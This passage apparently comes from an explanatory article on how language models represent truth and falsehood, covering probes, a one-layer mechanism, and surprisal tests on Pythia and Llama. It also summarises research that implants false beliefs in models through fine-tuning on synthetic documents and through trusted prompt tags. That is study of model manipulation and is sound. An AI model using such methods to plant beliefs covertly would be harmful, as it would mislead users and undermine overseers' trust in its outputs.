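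This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the label marks events that an article presents as not having happened, such as the resignation in "The minister did not resign". That sentence may be true, so the data show only that reports of things that didn't happen cluster together. The hypothesis is still plausible, since encyclopedias and conspiracy websites differ greatly in how many of their statements are true.

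The gain from detecting a falsehood is easy to calculate for artificial text. In the researchers' main experiment, each example has two subjects, each followed by an answer, like "Malta Valletta Brazil Brasília". Both answers are right in 99% of the examples, and both are chosen at random from 512 possible answers in the other 1%.

Suppose a model has memorised all the right answers but ignores whether the first pair is true. Its best strategy is to give the right second answer a probability of about 0.99 and to spread 0.01 over all 512. A right answer then has a surprisal of −log 0.99 = 0.01 nats, and a wrong one has −log(0.01/512) = 10.8 nats. A model that registers whether the first pair is true can be certain of the second answer after a true pair and give all 512 answers equal probability after a false one. The surprisals fall to 0 and log 512 = 6.2 nats, which saves

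0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 4.6 = 0.056 nats per example

If ρ is the share of true examples and the number of possible answers is very large, the saving is

H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

The gain is largest when half the examples are true, at 0.69 nats. It is small when falsehoods are rare, but training can still achieve it.

### How a single layer can do it

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a model with only one layer could register a mismatch. In their simplest version, each name has its own entries in the activations, and each token changes them:

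- A country adds to the entry for its capital and subtracts from its own.
- A capital adds to the entry for its country and subtracts from its own.

If all these changes have a size of 1, the effects of "Malta" and "Valletta" cancel exactly, while those of "Malta" and "Canberra" leave +1 for Valletta, −1 for Malta, +1 for Australia and −1 for Canberra.

The next step is normalisation, a standard operation that divides each activation by the overall length of all the activations (the square root of the sum of their squares). Suppose the text continues with "Brazil", and after "Malta Valletta" the squares of the activations, including a 1 for Brasília, add up to 4. The length is then √4 = 2, so the entry for Brasília becomes 0.5. After "Malta Canberra", the four leftover entries raise the length to √8 ≈ 2.83, so the entry for Brasília becomes only 0.35.

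To get probabilities, the model multiplies each entry by a constant, takes the exponential and divides by the sum of the exponentials. With a constant of 16 and 512 possible answers, "Brasília" has a probability of about 85% after the true pair and 26% after the false one. "Valletta" also gets 26% after the false pair, because its entry did not cancel.

Normalisation also makes truth readable by a probe. Some activations, such as those that encode a token's position, have the same value before normalisation whether the pair is true or false. Normalisation shrinks them more after a false pair, so a probe can separate true from false using just one of them. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, in their simplified model, no weighted sum of the activations before normalisation can separate the two.

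In this model, the right answer is whichever one usually follows the subject in training, and wrong answers are random. A false claim that always took the same form and appeared as often as the truth would cancel just as well as the truth, which agrees with Krestnikov's finding for consistent rules. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that real false claims are not random in this way.

### Memorisation first, truth later

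When the researchers trained every part of a one-layer model, it learned in two phases. In the first 1,000 batches of 128 examples, it memorised the facts. At that point it gave the right second answer a probability of nearly 1 even when the first pair was false, so it had stored the facts but was not using them to detect falsehoods. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, a probe could suddenly separate true from false examples, and at about the same time the probability of the right second answer after a false pair fell.

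The rarer falsehoods were, the later the second phase came. It still occurred when only 0.1% of the examples were false, but not in the fully trained model when every example was true. Small models with 2, 5 or 9 layers went through the same two phases on ordinary English sentences about facts such as where people work. The researchers trained each of these models on only one type of fact, so the experiment doesn't show whether the signal carries over from one type to another.

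To look for the two phases in a larger model, they used saved copies of Pythia-6.9B, an open model that learned from ordinary web text, from different points in its training. They placed true or false statements before a final statement. The table gives the share of facts the model completed correctly, how much more uncertain its next-word prediction was after false statements than after true ones (the difference in average surprisal), and the AUC of a probe for whether the preceding statements were true:

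| Training step | Facts completed | Added uncertainty | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see a resemblance to the two phases in these numbers, because the added uncertainty keeps growing after memorisation has nearly levelled off. The resemblance is weak, since at step 3,000 the added uncertainty had reached 42% of its final value while memorisation had reached only 28%, so falsehoods affected the predictions before the model had stored most of the facts. The researchers suggest that this is because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. They also found no sign that normalisation creates the signal in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. The one-layer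 model therefore shows one way training could produce a truth signal, and larger models may do it differently.

### Surprise after a falsehood

The hypothesis also suggests testing whether a model detects falsehood by measuring how a false word affects the surprisal of the words that follow, rather than the surprisal of the false word itself. Ravfogel and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B and statements about which languages people speak. They put two false statements or two true ones before a new statement and measured the surprisal of the correct language in the new statement. It was 1.52 nats higher after the false statements, which made the correct language about 4.5 times less probable.

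Unlike the usual comparison, this test measures the same word in both conditions, so the word's frequency, its length and how well it fits its own sentence can't explain the difference. When Shi and colleagues put a false premise about Malta's capital before a true one, the model could copy "Brasília" from the premise, but here the earlier statements are about other people.

The earlier statements still differ in more than truth, since the false ones contain less probable combinations of words. A model might become less certain after any surprising text, or it might learn from two wrong examples to expect more wrong answers. Researchers could separate these possibilities by adding a third condition with surprising truths, such as Reno being west of Los Angeles. If the right answer became as improbable after these truths as after the false statements, the model would be responding to improbable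 text instead of falsehood.

The researchers also added the difference between the average activations for true and false statements to the model's activations at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the right language, even after false statements, which is evidence that the direction affects the model's predictions and isn't just readable by a probe. It doesn't show what the direction represents, because a direction for general confidence might have the same effect.

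### Training a model on falsehoods

Researchers can also train an existing model on falsehoods and see what changes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues did this with 24 false claims and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one claim at a time. For each claim, language models wrote about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, set in a world where the claim is true. The researchers mixed these with the same number of ordinary web texts and trained the model to predict them. The claims had four levels of plausibility:

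| Type of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training text ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The study didn't measure surprisal, but the training almost certainly lowered it for the false claims, because training raises the probability a model assigns to the text it is trained on. A test based on surprisal would then miss these falsehoods.

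The training did more than make the model repeat the documents. A model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature when it wrote code for an oven. It usually kept to such claims when another model argued against them. In a second model, Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning (up to about 1,200 tokens) made almost no difference.

A prompt that asserted the falsehood also affected the model's answers to related questions, but the effect often disappeared when someone challenged the claim. Obvious errors were less stable even after training. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text. Whether a model seems to have accepted a falsehood can therefore depend on the question.

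The truth probes mentioned earlier tended to classify the implanted falsehoods as true, and they also classified the corresponding truths as false. The same happened when the falsehoods were introduced by prompting, even though the prompted claims didn't hold up well when challenged. A truth probe's classification of a statement can therefore change even when the model has accepted the statement only superficially.

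Slocum and colleagues then tested whether any direction in the activations still separated the implanted falsehoods from genuine facts. They trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on documents containing 20 false and 20 true claims, and also used 20 facts that weren't in those documents. They fitted a probe to statements about 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The probe identified most of the falsehoods, but it missed all the false claims about events after the original training text ended and three of the five about earlier events.

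Those misses are to be expected, because a model whose training text ended before January 2025 can't have learned what Indonesia did that month, so it had no stored fact for the false claim to contradict. The false law of gravity, however, contradicts a lot of training text, from physics textbooks to statements about the length of the year.

The probe's successes are harder to interpret. The researchers included true claims in the new training documents partly to stop the probe from just recognising which claims came from those documents. When they left the true claims out, the probe detected more of the falsehoods about earlier events, so traces of the extra training help a probe. The generated documents also contain more words that express surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe partly relied on features related to how normal a text is. Slocum and colleagues therefore caution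 that a model may represent an implanted claim differently without treating it as false.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept statements that a special tag in the prompt marks as facts. The researchers put false statements from Marks and Tegmark in the prompt, with or without the tag, and counted words related to falsity using a lens, a method that translates activations into words. The trained models averaged 0.31 to 0.34 such words per layer without the tag and at most 0.01 with it. When someone disputed a tagged falsehood, the trained models held to it in 47% to 55% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. The original model also had the highest count of falsity words.

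The statements were the same with and without the tag, so their wording can't explain the difference. An internal signal of falsehood can therefore depend on how the prompt presents a statement as well as on the facts a model has stored. The low count doesn't prove that the tagged falsehoods were indistinguishable from truths, because a lens only detects information it can translate into words about falsity. Fitting a probe to tagged true and false statements, as Slocum and colleagues did for implanted claims, would be a stricter test.
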